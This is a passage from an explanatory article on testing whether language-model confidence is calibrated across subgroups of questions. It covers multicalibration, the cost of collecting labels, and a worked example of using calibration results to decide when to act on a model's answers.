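Ordinary corrections improved the pooled calibration but often worsened it on questions where the model had been well calibrated. A correction based on $\hat{\delta}(x)$ lowered the error in both kinds of miscalibrated region and barely changed calibration on the well-calibrated questions. In the MMLU results above, an ordinary correction was nearly as good as multicalibration. The results may differ because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar looked specifically at regions the method had picked out for their errors, while MMLU's topics may cut across such regions. They also found that a local correction helps most where the errors vary a lot between questions, and they didn't in every combination.

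The method has practical limits. The question sets had between about 12,000 and 193,000 labelled items, far more than most users could collect. All 12 models were base models, so chatbots may behave differently. The regions also come without names or explanations, so someone has to read the questions in each to work out what they have in common.

### Endless groups and costly labels

One objection to testing by group is that there is no natural place to stop dividing the groups. Law questions can be narrowed to contract law, then to Scottish contract law, then to Scottish contract law questions with a double negative. Eventually every question is its own group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* points out that calibration in every group would then require knowing the true probability for each question. Detommaso and colleagues add that nobody could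 learn this without seeing every possible question.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration, proves that for any collection of large groups there is a predictor that is approximately calibrated on all of them. This predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. So having many groups isn't a problem as long as each one is large and easy to define. Small groups remain a problem for any method because they have too few labels.

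A tester can stop dividing groups when further division wouldn't change any decision. If a law firm would treat contract law and property law the same way whatever the results, it doesn't need a separate test for each. A search like Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's can then check for large regions missing from the list.

The second objection is that testing many tasks takes too much labelling. If a model is 80% accurate, testing it on 57 tasks to within 5 percentage points takes about 14,000 labelled answers, and in medicine or law an expert may have to label each one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reply that most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, so the only extra work is to collect the model's confidence. This is true of multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, but not of essays or advice, where researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a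 right answer or how to measure confidence in it.

Existing benchmarks also can't replace labels from the task a user cares about. Multicalibration's guarantees hold only for questions like those in the data used for the correction, and Detommaso and colleagues warn that the guarantees don't hold for prompts designed to mislead the model. To use fewer labels, an evaluator can test many tasks roughly, with about 62 labels each, then collect more for tasks where the result is close to a decision threshold. Signals that need no labels can help rule out tasks the model is bad at, but they don't measure calibration.

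### Using the results to make a decision

How precise a test needs to be depends on what the confidence is for. Suppose a company gains 1 when it acts on a right answer, loses 3 when it acts on a wrong one, and gains nothing when it passes the question to an employee. If the answer has a chance p of being right, acting on it gains

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

on average. This is positive when p is above 75%, so the company should act on answers with a confidence above 75% if the model is calibrated.

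When the model states 80% confidence, its answer looks good enough to act on, with an expected gain of 0.20 per action. But if such answers are right only 65% of the time on this task, the company loses 0.40 per action on average, or 400 over 1,000 actions instead of the expected gain of 200.

The company can find this out with a fairly small test. If it checks 100 of the answers given with 80% confidence and 65 are right, the 95% range for their accuracy is about 56% to 74%. The whole range is below the 75% needed, so the company should stop acting on such answers for this task. With only 62 labels and a similar accuracy, the range would be about 53% to 77%, which includes 75%, so the test would be inconclusive.

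We can use the same figures to estimate what labels are worth. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model's answers with 80% confidence are overconfident by 5 points on average across tasks, with a real standard deviation of 5.7 points. On a new task, these answers are right 75% of the time on average, so acting on them without a test has an expected gain of zero. If the company first labels 100 of them and acts on the rest only when the shrunken estimate of accuracy is above 75%, its average gain per remaining answer is about 0.07 times the gain from one right action. For a task with 10,000 such answers, the total is about 700 times that gain, so testing is worthwhile if a label costs less than seven times the gain from one right action.
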